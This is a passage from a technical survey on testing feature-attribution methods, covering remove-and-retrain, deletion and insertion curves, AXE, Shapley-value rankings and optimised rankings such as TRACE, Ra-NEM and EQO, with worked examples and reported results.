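If the problem is that the model was not trained on inputs with missing features, one remedy is to train it on them. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes attributions for the whole dataset, removes the top-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new model on the result and measures its accuracy. If the top-ranked pixels were the important ones, the new model should do badly. Surprisingly, Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods were no better than random selection at choosing which pixels to remove.

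Cai and colleagues reproduced this result on three small image datasets and traced it largely to negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions, so pixels with strongly negative attributions stay in the image, and these often belong to the object. Suppose a network gives two classes equal scores, and a feature raises the score of the correct class by 1 and that of the other class by 2. The probability of the correct class falls from 50 to 27 percent, so the feature gets a negative attribution even though it is evidence for the correct class. Once ROAR has removed the features with higher attributions, a retrained model can learn to rely on this one.

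Redundant features cause a similar problem. If two features carry the same information and the model uses only one, a correct attribution ranks that one first. When ROAR removes it and retrains, the new model relies on the other feature and accuracy barely falls. The correct attribution then scores poorly, because ROAR measures what information remains in the data rather than what the original model used.

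Cai and colleagues therefore keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. Their least compute-intensive version retrains only the final layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the usual passes, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the other layers stay fixed, the test also stays closer to the original model. With 90 percent of the pixels removed, Integrated Gradients ranked highest on one of the three datasets and lowest on another under ROAR, but first on all three under every test that keeps the top pixels.

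They trust the new tests mainly because this result matches theory. Integrated Gradients takes account of a baseline and plain gradients do not, so they expected it to score better. This is a reasonable check on the tests, but a test chosen because it agrees with a theory is no longer independent evidence for that theory. The new tests did produce one result unfavorable to Integrated Gradients, which was barely distinguishable from random on SwinT, a transformer trained on ImageNet.

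### Training with deletions

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth train the model once, on images that each have one patch deleted. They then delete one patch at a time from a test image, so the altered test images resemble the training images. The score is the rank correlation between the patches' attributions and the resulting drops in output. The patch deleted in training is chosen independently of the image, so unlike in ROAR, the position of the gap can't reveal the class. They report consistent results with different baseline images and training runs.

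The drawback is that someone who wants to explain an existing model has to train a different one. The test also measures only leave-one-out effects, because it deletes one patch at a time. In the running example, these effects are 10, 10 and 6 for A, B and C, so the correct Shapley values of 5, 5 and 6 would get a rank correlation of −1, the worst possible. The test shows whether an attribution predicts the effects of single deletions, which an attribution that divides joint effects fairly may fail to do.

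### Testing on real cases only

Rawal and colleagues' test for tabular data, AXE, avoids altered inputs by using only real cases and the model's outputs for them. For each case, it takes the n features with the largest attributions and finds the k cases in the data that are most similar on those features alone (k here is the number of neighbours, not features). It then predicts the model's output for the case from the model's outputs for those neighbours. The score is the share of cases for which this prediction is correct.

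The AXE paper illustrates the method's advantage with a model that outputs 1 if x₁ is above 0 and ignores x₂. PGI, a widely used deletion-style score, adds random noise to the top-ranked features and measures the average change in output. At the point (2, 2), small amounts of noise never take x₁ below 0, so PGI is zero whether the explanation names x₁ or x₂. Noise large enough to change the output tends to create unrealistic cases. AXE instead uses the point's neighbours on the feature that the explanation names. Neighbours with similar x₁ values nearly all have the same output, so the correct explanation scores close to 1. Neighbours with similar x₂ values have mixed outputs, so the wrong explanation scores about 0.5.

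Rawal and colleagues also tried their test, AXE, on models designed to fool SHAP and LIME. These models decide real cases by a protected feature such as race or sex, but ignore it on the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME generates. They wrote explanations by hand, some correctly naming the protected feature and others naming a decoy, and checked which scored higher. On credit and crime data, PGI failed to score the correct explanation higher in 3 of 10 checks. PGU, which adds noise to the features ranked as unimportant, failed in 7, and AXE passed all 10. For one credit model, the correct explanation scored 0.032 on PGI and the decoy 0.148, while on AXE they scored 1.00 and 0.68.

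AXE has the opposite weakness from a deletion test. Like conditional Shapley values, it rewards features that predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. An explanation that listed a close proxy in place of a protected feature the model uses would therefore probably pass.

### Language models

Deleting words leaves broken text, so tests for language models face the same problem. One response is to remove words at random, with probabilities based on their attributions. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a version in which each word has a score between 0 and 1, and the test keeps the word with that probability. The test blanks out the other words' internal representations and measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word shift. A companion test removes words with those probabilities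 instead.

The flaw is that a method that gives words higher scores overall keeps more of them. On film reviews with the model Llama, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. Random scores came second of eight on the keeping test because they left so much of the review intact.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

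$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36 without changing their order. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text, and the tester repeats the comparison for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

With this correction, random scores had the lowest average on the keeping test for both Llama and Mistral, another language model. The removing test still did not clearly separate random scores from the real methods. With Llama, random scores beat three of the eight methods on average, and with Mistral they beat all eight on one set of film reviews. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the attributions put the top words in the wrong order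 or the models need more context to do the task at all.

Grad-ELLM, the paper's own attribution method, had the best average on the removing test for both models, but with Llama it drops from first to fourth if one of the five datasets is left out. On that dataset, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, several methods scored above 2, meaning that blanking out some of the words shifted the model's output more than twice as far as blanking out all of them. Scores above 1 suggest that partly blanked text disrupted the model more than fully blanked text did, which is the out-of-distribution problem again.

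### How far the tests agree

Tests that measure the same property should rank attribution methods in a similar order. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, checked this on five tabular datasets, using linear models and small neural networks. They computed attributions with Deep SHAP, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, each with four baselines, and added random attributions. They ranked them all by three measures: PGI; ablation, which tracks how the model's performance falls as features are altered in order of rank; and the similarity of each set of attributions to the others. The three measures produced rankings that had little in common.

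The similarity measure is weak evidence, because it would favour bad attributions if most of the candidates were bad. The disagreement between PGI and ablation is more worrying, since both alter the top-ranked features and measure the effect on the model. Barr and colleagues also compared the tests on a linear model with known attributions, shuffling a growing share of them among the cases. A sound test should give steadily worse scores as that share grows, which ablation did but PGI did not.

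PGI also depended on the number of features altered. When Integrated Gradients was applied to a neural network that detects spam, one baseline ranked first when up to 11 features were altered, another from 12 to 41, and another beyond that. Changing the type of noise also changed the ranking, and with one type, random attributions scored better than those from a sensible baseline. A top-k score for a single k is therefore weak evidence, and a study that reports one should also report scores for neighbouring values of k.

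The repaired tests also give conflicting results. Hesse and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, lowered the score of every method they combined it with. Cai and colleagues found that adding noise in the same way to Integrated Gradients raised its score from 21.5 to 30.1 on ResNet50 and from 3.3 to 30.1 on SwinT. Both groups had trained their models to cope with missing pixels, so unfamiliar inputs are not an obvious explanation for the conflict. But Hesse and colleagues measure how well attributions predict the effect of deleting one patch, while Cai and colleagues measure how much a model can still recognise from the top-ranked pixels, and a method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

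## Does ranking by Shapley value find the best top-k features?

Even if a baseline removes a feature completely and never creates strange inputs, sorting the features by Shapley value does not always give the best possible score on a deletion test. It does when the features do not interact, and in some models where they do. In other models a different ranking scores better, and sometimes no ranking is best for every k.

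### Models without interactions

If features do not interact, feature i adds the same amount cᵢ to every set, so its Shapley value is cᵢ and

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Keeping only a set T of k features gives v(∅) plus the contributions of the features in T, which is highest when T contains the k features with the largest contributions. Removing T leaves v(N) minus the same contributions, which is lowest for the same T. The k features with the highest Shapley values are therefore the best ones to keep and the best ones to remove. Because this holds for every k, ranking by Shapley value also maximizes the area under the insertion curve and minimizes the area under the deletion curve.

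The proof requires ranking by signed values. With contributions of 5, −4 and 3, removing the top two by absolute value (5 and −4) lowers the output by 1, while removing the 5 and the 3 lowers it by 8.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, extend the result to models that apply an increasing function h to a sum:

$$v(S) = h\Bigl(\gamma_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \gamma_i\Bigr)$$

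Logistic regression is the best-known case, where h turns log-odds into a probability. The curve of h creates interactions of every order, but they do no harm to the ranking. If γᵢ is at least as large as γⱼ, adding i to any set gives at least as high an output as adding j, so i's Shapley value is at least as high as j's. The Shapley order is therefore the order of the γ's. The k features with the largest γ's have the largest sum, and because h is increasing, they also give the highest output. Hama and colleagues prove the result for the insertion area by swapping neighbours in the ranking, which changes only one point on the curve. (The last inequality in their proof points the wrong way, but the argument is sound.)

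This guarantee requires a single fixed baseline. The background value function averages over many baselines, so which of two features adds more can depend on the other features present. The guarantee also isn't a reason to choose SHAP over Integrated Gradients, because Hama and colleagues show that both methods rank features in the same order in these models if h is differentiable.

### How interactions break the ranking

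In other models, a single interaction between two features can make the Shapley order suboptimal. In an example from Hama and colleagues, three features produce outputs of 3, 2 and 1 on their own, and the first two have a negative interaction. If the interaction is −1.5, each of the two loses 0.75, so the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Adding the features in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, for an insertion area of 11. Adding the third feature before the second gives 3, 4 and 4.5, for an area of 11.5.

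The reason is that an interaction affects the insertion curve only once all its members are present. Hama and colleagues express the area in terms of the weights c_T from the uniqueness proof, where c_T is the size of the interaction in group T. In the notation used here,

$$\text{Insertion} = n\,v(\varnothing) + \sum_{T \neq \varnothing} c_T\,\bigl(n - \ell(T) + 1\bigr)$$

where ℓ(T) is the position of T's last member in the ranking. A good ranking completes groups with positive interactions early and delays those with negative ones. The Shapley value instead gives each member c_T/|T|, regardless of when the others arrive. With only two features this makes no difference, because their Shapley values differ by exactly as much as the outputs with each feature alone.

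Redundant features cause the same problem. *MinShap* (2026) notes that ranking by Shapley value cannot in general recover the best subset. Suppose two features carry the same information and produce 10 either alone or together, while a third always adds 4. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4, so the top two are the duplicates, which together produce 10, while either duplicate with the third feature would produce 14. The duplicates are still the best pair to remove if the goal is to lower the output, because removing them leaves 4, while removing one duplicate and the third feature leaves 10.

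In the running example, the Shapley values of 5, 5 and 6 put C first. Removing features in the order C, A, B gives a deletion curve of 16, 10, 0, 0, while the order A, C, B gives 16, 6, 0, 0. The second curve is as low as possible at every step, so there is a best ranking for deletion and the Shapley order misses it. For keeping features, no such ranking exists:

| k | Best set to keep | Output | Best set to remove | Output left |
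|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 6 | A or B | 6 |
| 2 | A and B | 10 | C with either A or B | 0 |

The best single feature to keep is C, but the best pair does not include C. The top two features of any ranking include its top one, so no ranking can be best for both k = 1 and k = 2.

According to *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, one ranking gives the highest possible output for every k when the best sets are nested, so that each contains the previous one. The sets are always nested when features don't interact. When they are not nested, even a method that maximises the insertion area directly, as that paper's Ra-NEM tries to, will miss the best set for at least one k. In the running example, the order C, A, B has the largest area, 28, but its top two features produce an output of only 6, so finding the best pair requires a search over pairs.

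### Scoring what a set produces and what it leaves

Shapley rankings do better on a score that combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Subtracting the second from the first gives v(T_k) − v(N∖T_k), which is high when the top k features produce a lot by themselves and the rest produce little. If no interaction involves more than two features, then for every set S

$$v(S) - v(N \setminus S) = 2\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - \bigl[v(N) - v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

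To see why, consider a pair of features that produces c together and nothing otherwise. The left side is c if S contains both, 0 if it contains one, and −c if it contains neither. Adding either feature to S therefore changes the left side by c, which is twice that feature's Shapley value of c/2. Adding a feature that produces c by itself changes the left side from −c to c. That is a change of 2c, also twice the feature's Shapley value. By linearity, the same holds for any sum of such games.

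The right side is highest when S contains the k features with the largest Shapley values. The Shapley order is therefore best on the combined score for every k, and it also gives the largest insertion area minus deletion area. This is why C, A, B came first on that difference in the running example. In the example from Hama and colleagues, the Shapley order scores 11 − 4 = 7, and the order that beat it on insertion scores 11.5 − 5 = 6.5. The Banzhaf value has the same advantage because it splits a pair's interaction in the same way.

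The guarantee can fail when three or more features interact. In the earlier model, three features produce 9 only if all three are present, and a fourth always adds 2.5. The Shapley values are 3, 3, 3 and 2.5, so the top two features both come from the group of three. Those two produce 0 by themselves, and deleting them leaves 2.5, so their combined score is −2.5. One of them together with the fourth feature would produce 2.5, and deleting both would leave 0, for a score of 2.5. Over the whole curve, the Shapley order scores 13, and moving the fourth feature to second place raises the score to 14.

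Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove a more general limit in *TreeGrad-Ranker*. With more than three features, for any attribution method that satisfies linearity, there is some pair of sets whose combined scores it cannot reliably compare. In the worst case, a decision based on the attributions is no more reliable than a coin toss. Intuitively, n attributions cannot preserve all the information in a table of 2ⁿ outputs. The result does not show how often real models lead to wrong comparisons.

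### Shapley values as the answer to a regression

SHAP is closer to a removal test than its axioms suggest. Theorem 2 in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, the basis of Kernel SHAP, shows that Shapley values solve a regression problem. Among all attributions that sum to v(N) − v(∅), they minimise

$$\sum_{\varnothing \neq S \subsetneq N} w_{|S|}\Bigl[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad w_s = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

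The term in brackets is the error from predicting the output on S as the sum of its members' attributions. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, trace this connection to 1988 work by Abraham Charnes and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee came across the econometric version while preparing their paper.

With three features, the weight is 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3 for sets of one and also for sets of two, so all six sets count equally. Let a, b and c be the attributions of A, B and C, with a + b + c = 16. This sum lets us write the prediction for each pair in terms of the missing feature:

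| Features present | Output | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | a | −a |
| B | 0 | b | −b |
| C | 6 | c | 6 − c |
| B, C | 6 | 16 − a | a − 10 |
| A, C | 6 | 16 − b | b − 10 |
| A, B | 10 | 16 − c | c − 6 |

The squared errors add up to

$$\bigl[a^2 + (a-10)^2\bigr] + \bigl[b^2 + (b-10)^2\bigr] + 2(c-6)^2$$

The first part is smallest at a = 5, the second at b = 5 and the third at c = 6. These values sum to 16, as required, so they are the solution. Their total squared error is 100. Adding the features in the fixed order A, B, C gives attributions of 0, 10 and 6, which also sum to 16 but have a total squared error of 200.

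SHAP values therefore get the best possible score on one particular removal test, which measures how well the attributions predict the output across every subset of features. A top-k test follows a single chain of subsets. For the order C, A, B, the deletion curve uses the full set, then A and B, then B, then the empty set. With 20 features, a curve uses 21 of the 1,048,576 subsets. The deletion curve also rewards a fast fall in output rather than the accurate amounts that the regression rewards.

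In models with more features, the weights are largest for very small and very large sets. With ten features, a set of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a set of five. Kernel SHAP samples subsets with probabilities proportional to these weights, which Musco and Witter regard as a heuristic. Their alternative, Leverage SHAP, picks a size from 1 to n − 1 uniformly at random, then a random set of that size. Its error was about half that of the Kernel SHAP version in the SHAP software.

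The regression also explains when a Shapley ranking goes wrong. Li and colleagues prove that the top k features by Shapley value are optimal for the additive model that fits v best under these weights, so any loss comes from that model's errors in approximating v. In the running example, the additive model predicts 11 for A and C and 10 for A and B, so it ranks A and C higher, even though A and C produce 6 and A and B produce 10. If the additive model is never wrong by more than e, the output from keeping the Shapley top k is within 2e of the best possible. A user who has already run the model being explained on many subsets could therefore check how large these errors are before trusting a top-k list.

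### How Shapley rankings compare with other methods

Hama and colleagues compared attribution methods on two neural networks. One predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, most of them binary. The other predicts the mass of electron pairs from 16 measurements of collisions at CERN. For each case, they used a similar real case with a very different prediction as the baseline, which should keep inputs that mix feature values from the two cases fairly realistic.

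They then changed one feature at a time from its value in the first case to its value in the second. For insertion, the features expected to raise the output most went first, and for deletion, those expected to lower it most. The score is the area between the resulting curve and a straight line joining its ends, so higher is better on both tests. These are the averages over 391 houses and 2,000 collisions:

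| Ranking | Houses, insertion | Houses, deletion | Collisions, insertion | Collisions, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| Gradient × input | 0.206 | 0.185 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Random | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Kernel SHAP came first in three of the four columns and practically tied for first in the fourth. It also came first on both tests when the researchers paired collisions at random or used the average collision as the baseline. Shapley rankings can therefore do very well on these tests, though they aren't guaranteed to be optimal.

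But Kernel SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients was small, at about 10 percent on insertion for houses and 1 to 3 percent for collisions. It also took far more computation, using 120,000 samples for the housing model, while Integrated Gradients evaluated 500 points along a line. Gradient × input was at a disadvantage because it doesn't use the baseline. The comparison also doesn't show how far Kernel SHAP was from the best possible ranking, because 38 features have far too many orders to check.

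### WeightedSHAP

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, argued that other weightings could produce better rankings than the Shapley value does. The Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions to sets of each size, then gives every size equal weight, as efficiency requires. A ranking doesn't need efficiency, so WeightedSHAP tries several semivalues, which can weight the sizes unequally, and picks the one that does best on a score the user chooses.

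The score in their experiments is the recovery error

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl|v(N) - v(T_k)\bigr|$$

where T_k contains the k features with the largest attributions in absolute value, and v is the conditional value function. A low error means that the top features soon bring the output close to the original prediction.

Kwon and Zou begin with linear models of two correlated, zero-mean normal features. They map the inputs for which the Shapley value ranks the wrong feature first, as judged by recovery error, and find more of them at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0.2. For example, with a correlation of 0.6, the model 1.5x₁ + x₂ outputs 0.5 for the input (−1, 2). The expected output is −2.1 given x₁ alone and 3.8 given x₂ alone. The Shapley values are −2.7 for x₁ and 3.2 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first. But recovery error is lower for x₁, because −2.1 is closer to 0.5 than 3.8 is.

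It is debatable whether the Shapley value is wrong here, since x₁ alone suggests a negative output and the actual output is positive. The example does not contradict the result that Shapley rankings are always optimal for two features, because that result concerns signed rankings and tests that reward a higher output. It also does not contradict the result for models without interactions, because the correlation creates an interaction of −1.2 in v even though the model is linear.

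With 100 features and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, Kwon and Zou obtained these averages over 100 test inputs:

| Weighting | Recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Shapley) | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Largest sets only (leave-one-out) | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Learned weights (WeightedSHAP) | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The learned weights more than halved the recovery error, but they were chosen to minimise it. Equal weights were one of the options, so WeightedSHAP could not do worse than the Shapley value. Leave-one-out was not tuned in this way, and it improved on the Shapley value by only about 10 percent. Moving away from equal weights can also increase estimation error, as the last column shows. Contributions to the largest sets were the most informative in this simulation but also the hardest to estimate, and averaging over all sizes reduces the estimation error.

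The results on real data are more persuasive because some of the measures were not ones that WeightedSHAP optimised. Kwon and Zou explained gradient-boosted tree models on four regression and four classification datasets, choosing among 13 weightings. WeightedSHAP had lower recovery errors than the Shapley value, and its top features also predicted the true outcomes better. On a fraud dataset, its top 14 features scored 0.995 for separating the two classes, where 1 is perfect, and the Shapley ranking stayed below that. Kwon and Zou also show handwritten digits in which WeightedSHAP highlights the last stroke of a 9 that SHAP misses, but they selected images on which the two methods differed greatly. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of attributions, so the best weights depend on what the user wants.

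### Searching for a better ranking directly

Li and colleagues tested whether any weighting is consistently better. They trained decision trees on nine datasets and explained 200 predictions from each, using the Banzhaf value and nine weightings, including the Shapley value, that range from favouring small sets to favouring large ones. The weighting with the best insertion score often did not have the best deletion score, so replacing equal weights with another fixed weighting would not solve the problem.

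Their own method, TreeGrad-Ranker, searches for a set with a high combined score. It gives every feature a probability of being present, starting at one half, and calculates the rate at which the expected score would change as each probability rises. It then adjusts the probabilities to raise the expected score and repeats both steps, usually 100 times. A feature's attribution is the average of its rates of change across the repetitions. Stopping after one step would give the Banzhaf value. The attributions satisfy the dummy property and symmetry but not linearity, so the limit that Li and colleagues proved for linear methods does not apply.

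TreeGrad-Ranker clearly beat all the fixed weightings on insertion but was only competitive with them on deletion, although the paper's abstract reports significantly better results on both. In the running example, the rates of change are 5, 5 and 6 at every step, so the search returns the Shapley values. It also returns them for any model whose interactions involve at most two features, because the combined score is then additive. TreeGrad-Ranker's advantage over the Shapley value must therefore come from interactions among three or more features.

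## Can a deletion score take the place of the axioms?

The argument for replacing the axioms with a score is that an attribution should be faithful to the model and a deletion score measures faithfulness, so the best attribution is the one with the best score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* similarly argues that if the insertion and deletion curves capture a desirable property, then optimising the area under them is a principled way to produce attributions. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, add that researchers who judge methods by these scores have already shown that they want the ranking with the best score.

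Almost everyone agrees that attributions should be faithful to the model. An attribution can be unfaithful because it gets the amounts wrong or because it gets the order of the features wrong, so wanting faithfulness is not in itself a reason to prefer a deletion score to the axioms. A deletion score measures only part of faithfulness, even with a perfect baseline and realistic inputs, and it becomes less reliable when a method is designed to maximise it.

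### What the score ignores

A deletion test uses only the order of the attributions. In the running example, attributions of 0.01, 0.01 and 100 therefore get the same score for every k as the Shapley values of 5, 5 and 6, but only the Shapley values sum to the prediction of 16. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding a constant to every attribution never changes such a score. Adding 4 to each Shapley value gives 9, 9 and 10, which get the same score but sum to 28 instead of 16.

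A good deletion score doesn't guarantee consistency either. Suppose the joint effect of A and B grows from 10 to 11, so that the prediction rises to 17 and the Shapley values become 5.5, 5.5 and 6. Another method might return 5, 5 and 6 for the old model and 4, 4 and 9 for the new one. On both models, its attributions would sum to the prediction and its deletion scores would match SHAP's, but A's attribution would fall even though A contributes more than before.

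A deletion score does not enforce the other axioms either. If a fourth feature D has no effect on the model, attributions of 5, 5, 6 and 4 score as well as 5, 5, 6 and 0, because D ranks last either way. A test that removes one feature at a time has to remove either A or B first, so it cannot reward a method for treating them equally. Rankings also cannot be added across an ensemble, as Shapley values can. If A ranks first in one tree and B ranks first in another, the ranking for the trees' sum depends on how large the attributions are.

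The axioms also have a limitation, since they cannot show that a program has estimated the Shapley values badly. A deletion test uses the program's attributions to choose which features to remove and then runs the model, so it can expose an attribution that ranks a decisive feature last.

### Methods that optimise the score

TRACE, Wang and Wang's method, searches for the removal order with the best score. It divides an image into square patches, starts from one removal order and repeatedly swaps two patches in it. The search uses simulated annealing, which accepts some swaps that worsen the score early on so that the search doesn't get stuck at an order that no single swap can improve. Wang and Wang prove that finding the best order is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to find it every time.

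To see how close TRACE comes to the best possible curve, they divided images into only 16 patches and found the best set of patches to remove for each k separately. No ranking can beat the curve these sets produce, and TRACE's curve was almost indistinguishable from it. So a single ranking was nearly optimal for every k on these images, unlike in the running example, where the best single feature to keep is not part of the best pair.

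Using 49 patches, Wang and Wang scored TRACE and eight existing methods by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. On the image classifier ResNet-18, TRACE scored 31.7, compared with 16.2 for the best of the eight and 10.3 for Integrated Gradients. Across six classifiers and three baselines, TRACE's score was about 1.7 to 2.7 times that of its best competitor. SHAP was not among the eight. Ordering features by Shapley value gives the best possible combined score when no interaction involves more than two features, so TRACE could beat exact Shapley values only by using interactions among three or more features.

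TRACE orders the features, then uses a separate rule to turn the order into numbers for a heat map. The rule divides each feature's rank, counted from the bottom, by the number of features and raises the result to a chosen power. In the running example, the order C, A, B and a power of 2 give 0.44 for A, 0.11 for B and 1 for C. A's score is four times B's, although the two features are interchangeable, and a different power would change the ratio.

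Running a new search for every image is slow, so Ra-NEM, the method in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trains a second neural network to predict the ranking from the classifier's internal representations. During training, it keeps the k highest-ranked pixels for random values of k and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy. It adjusts the second network, but not the classifier, to keep the probability of the original class high.

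The paper tested Ra-NEM on four classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. RISE, one of the competitors, estimates importance by masking random parts of the image many times. Grad-SHAP approximates SHAP values from gradients. The scores are again insertion area minus deletion area, here on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
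| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.389 | 0.311 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.343 |

Ra-NEM has the best average but ranks fifth of nine on VGG16. The gap between Ra-NEM and Grad-SHAP is also weak evidence about exact Shapley values, because Grad-SHAP is a rough approximation of them. According to the paper, Ra-NEM's values give only an order and do not reflect how far the output falls. Ra-NEM could therefore replace a SHAP ranking, but not the SHAP values themselves.

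The paper replies that every method that reports a single map assumes the best sets are nested, meaning that the best k features are always among the best k + 1, because otherwise each k would need its own map. This is true of a map used to pick the best k features for every k. Shapley values do not need the assumption, because they divide a total among the features.

### Does a higher score mean a better explanation?

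Wang and Wang worry that every score has some explanation that maximises it, and ask, "is that the desired explanation?" One of their experiments gives a reason to doubt that it is. When TRACE optimised deletion alone, the patches it ranked lowest were often important, since removing them first also made the output fall quickly. With small patches, the easiest way to lower the output is to damage the image until the classifier fails. Wang and Wang therefore recommend large patches, and prefer tests that keep the top-ranked features to tests that remove them.

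Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show that optimising insertion alone can also give poor results. Their method, EQO, adjusts a set of nested masks on each image to keep the output for the original class high when between 10 and 90 percent of the image remains. On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, its insertion area was 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best of 11 existing methods. But its maps were fragmented, and its deletion scores were the worst of all the methods.

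Two further checks suggest that EQO found ways to trigger the classifier rather than finding the evidence behind the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan started from an entirely black image and used the optimiser to make a classifier predict a requested class. This worked for 93 to 100 percent of the requested classes, although a black image contains no evidence for any of them. During the insertion test, they also switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction. EQO kept about 80 percent of its insertion score, while the main existing methods kept 36 to 46 percent. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method.

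Combining insertion with deletion would not have exposed the problem. EQO's insertion area minus its deletion area is 0.544 for VGG16 and 0.642 for ResNet50, well above the 0.386 and 0.424 of the best existing methods. A filter that stops the optimiser from pushing the network's internal activity away from its values on the original image did help. In its strictest form, the filter reduced the insertion areas to 0.512 and 0.590 and cut success on black images to 0.1 percent. The filtered method still beat the existing ones, but its lead was about nine tenths smaller. Most of EQO's original lead probably came from the exploit, although the filter may also block some legitimate improvements.

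The check on internal channels depends on which layer one examines and how one switches channels off. On a vision transformer, a similar check that masked parts of the image did not distinguish EQO from two ordinary methods, though the black-image check did.

Nobody should assume that Ra-NEM shares EQO's fault. It predicts a ranking in one pass and cannot tune its answer to each test image, which leaves it less room for exploits. The paper defends it with several further results:

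- Ra-NEM's maps change little when someone adds slight noise to the image. The average change was 0.152, against 0.362 for RISE and 1.350 for Grad-SHAP.
- Its maps depend on the classifier. After randomising the classifier's weights, the new maps had a correlation of only 0.051 with the old ones.
- On ResNet50, removing 17 percent of the image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the predicted class. RISE needed 24 percent and Integrated Gradients 31 percent.
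- A version trained only with noise as the replacement scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the 0.468 of the full version, although the test used zeros and blurring.

Stability alone is weak evidence. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the most stable explanation is a constant one that ignores the image. The randomisation result rules that out for Ra-NEM, so the two results are stronger evidence together. But Grad-SHAP and RISE also pass the randomisation check, so it cannot explain why Ra-NEM scores higher. The test of how much to remove closely resembles the deletion curve and adds little independent support. The last result is the most persuasive because it shows that Ra-NEM's score doesn't depend on having trained with the test's replacement values. None of the four results shows whether the classifier reaches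 its output on the masked images in the same way as on the original, which is where EQO failed.

### Tests that use the amounts

Some tests compare the size of the attributions with the model's behaviour, which brings them closer to the axioms. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a property called sensitivity-n. It requires that, for every set of n features, the attributions in the set sum to the fall in output from removing it. (Here n is the size of the set, not the total number of features.) When the set contains all the features, this is efficiency. The running example shows what smaller sets require:

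| Number of features removed | Fall in output | Attributions of A, B and C that match |
|---|---|---|
| One | A: 10, B: 10, C: 6 | 10, 10, 6 |
| Two | A and B: 10, A and C: 16, B and C: 16 | 5, 5, 11 |
| Three | 16 | Any that sum to 16 |

No list of three numbers fits all the rows. In general, attributions can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the features don't interact in the value function.

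Because exact agreement cannot be achieved, Ancona and colleagues measure the correlation between the summed attributions and the falls in output. The correlation discards much of what made the property attractive. For pairs of features, the Shapley values sum to 10, 11 and 11, while the output falls by 10, 16 and 16, yet the correlation is 1. Attributions of 0.01, 0.01 and 100 also have a correlation of 1 for pairs. For single features, both sets of attributions have a correlation of −1.

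The correlation can still be a better guide than a deletion curve. In AttributionLab, where the correct attributions are known, Zhang and colleagues found that sensitivity-n ranked methods more accurately than insertion or deletion did on the network that identifies the most common colour. The sensitivity-n ranking had a correlation with the true ranking of 0.81 when the network ignored unfamiliar colours and 0.65 when it reacted to them. The better of insertion and deletion reached 0.61 and 0.47 in the same two cases.

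Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with a squared error, which they call infidelity. Their definition covers any change to the input, including added noise. For the removal of a random set of features R, it becomes

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in R}\phi_i - \bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus R)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The attributions are used to predict how far the output will fall, and lower infidelity means better predictions. This score does depend on the sizes of the attributions. If we remove each feature and each pair in turn, the squared errors sum to 100 for the Shapley values and to more than 23,000 for attributions of 0.01, 0.01 and 100.

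But a tester has to decide which sets to remove and how often, and every choice has its own best attributions. In the running example:

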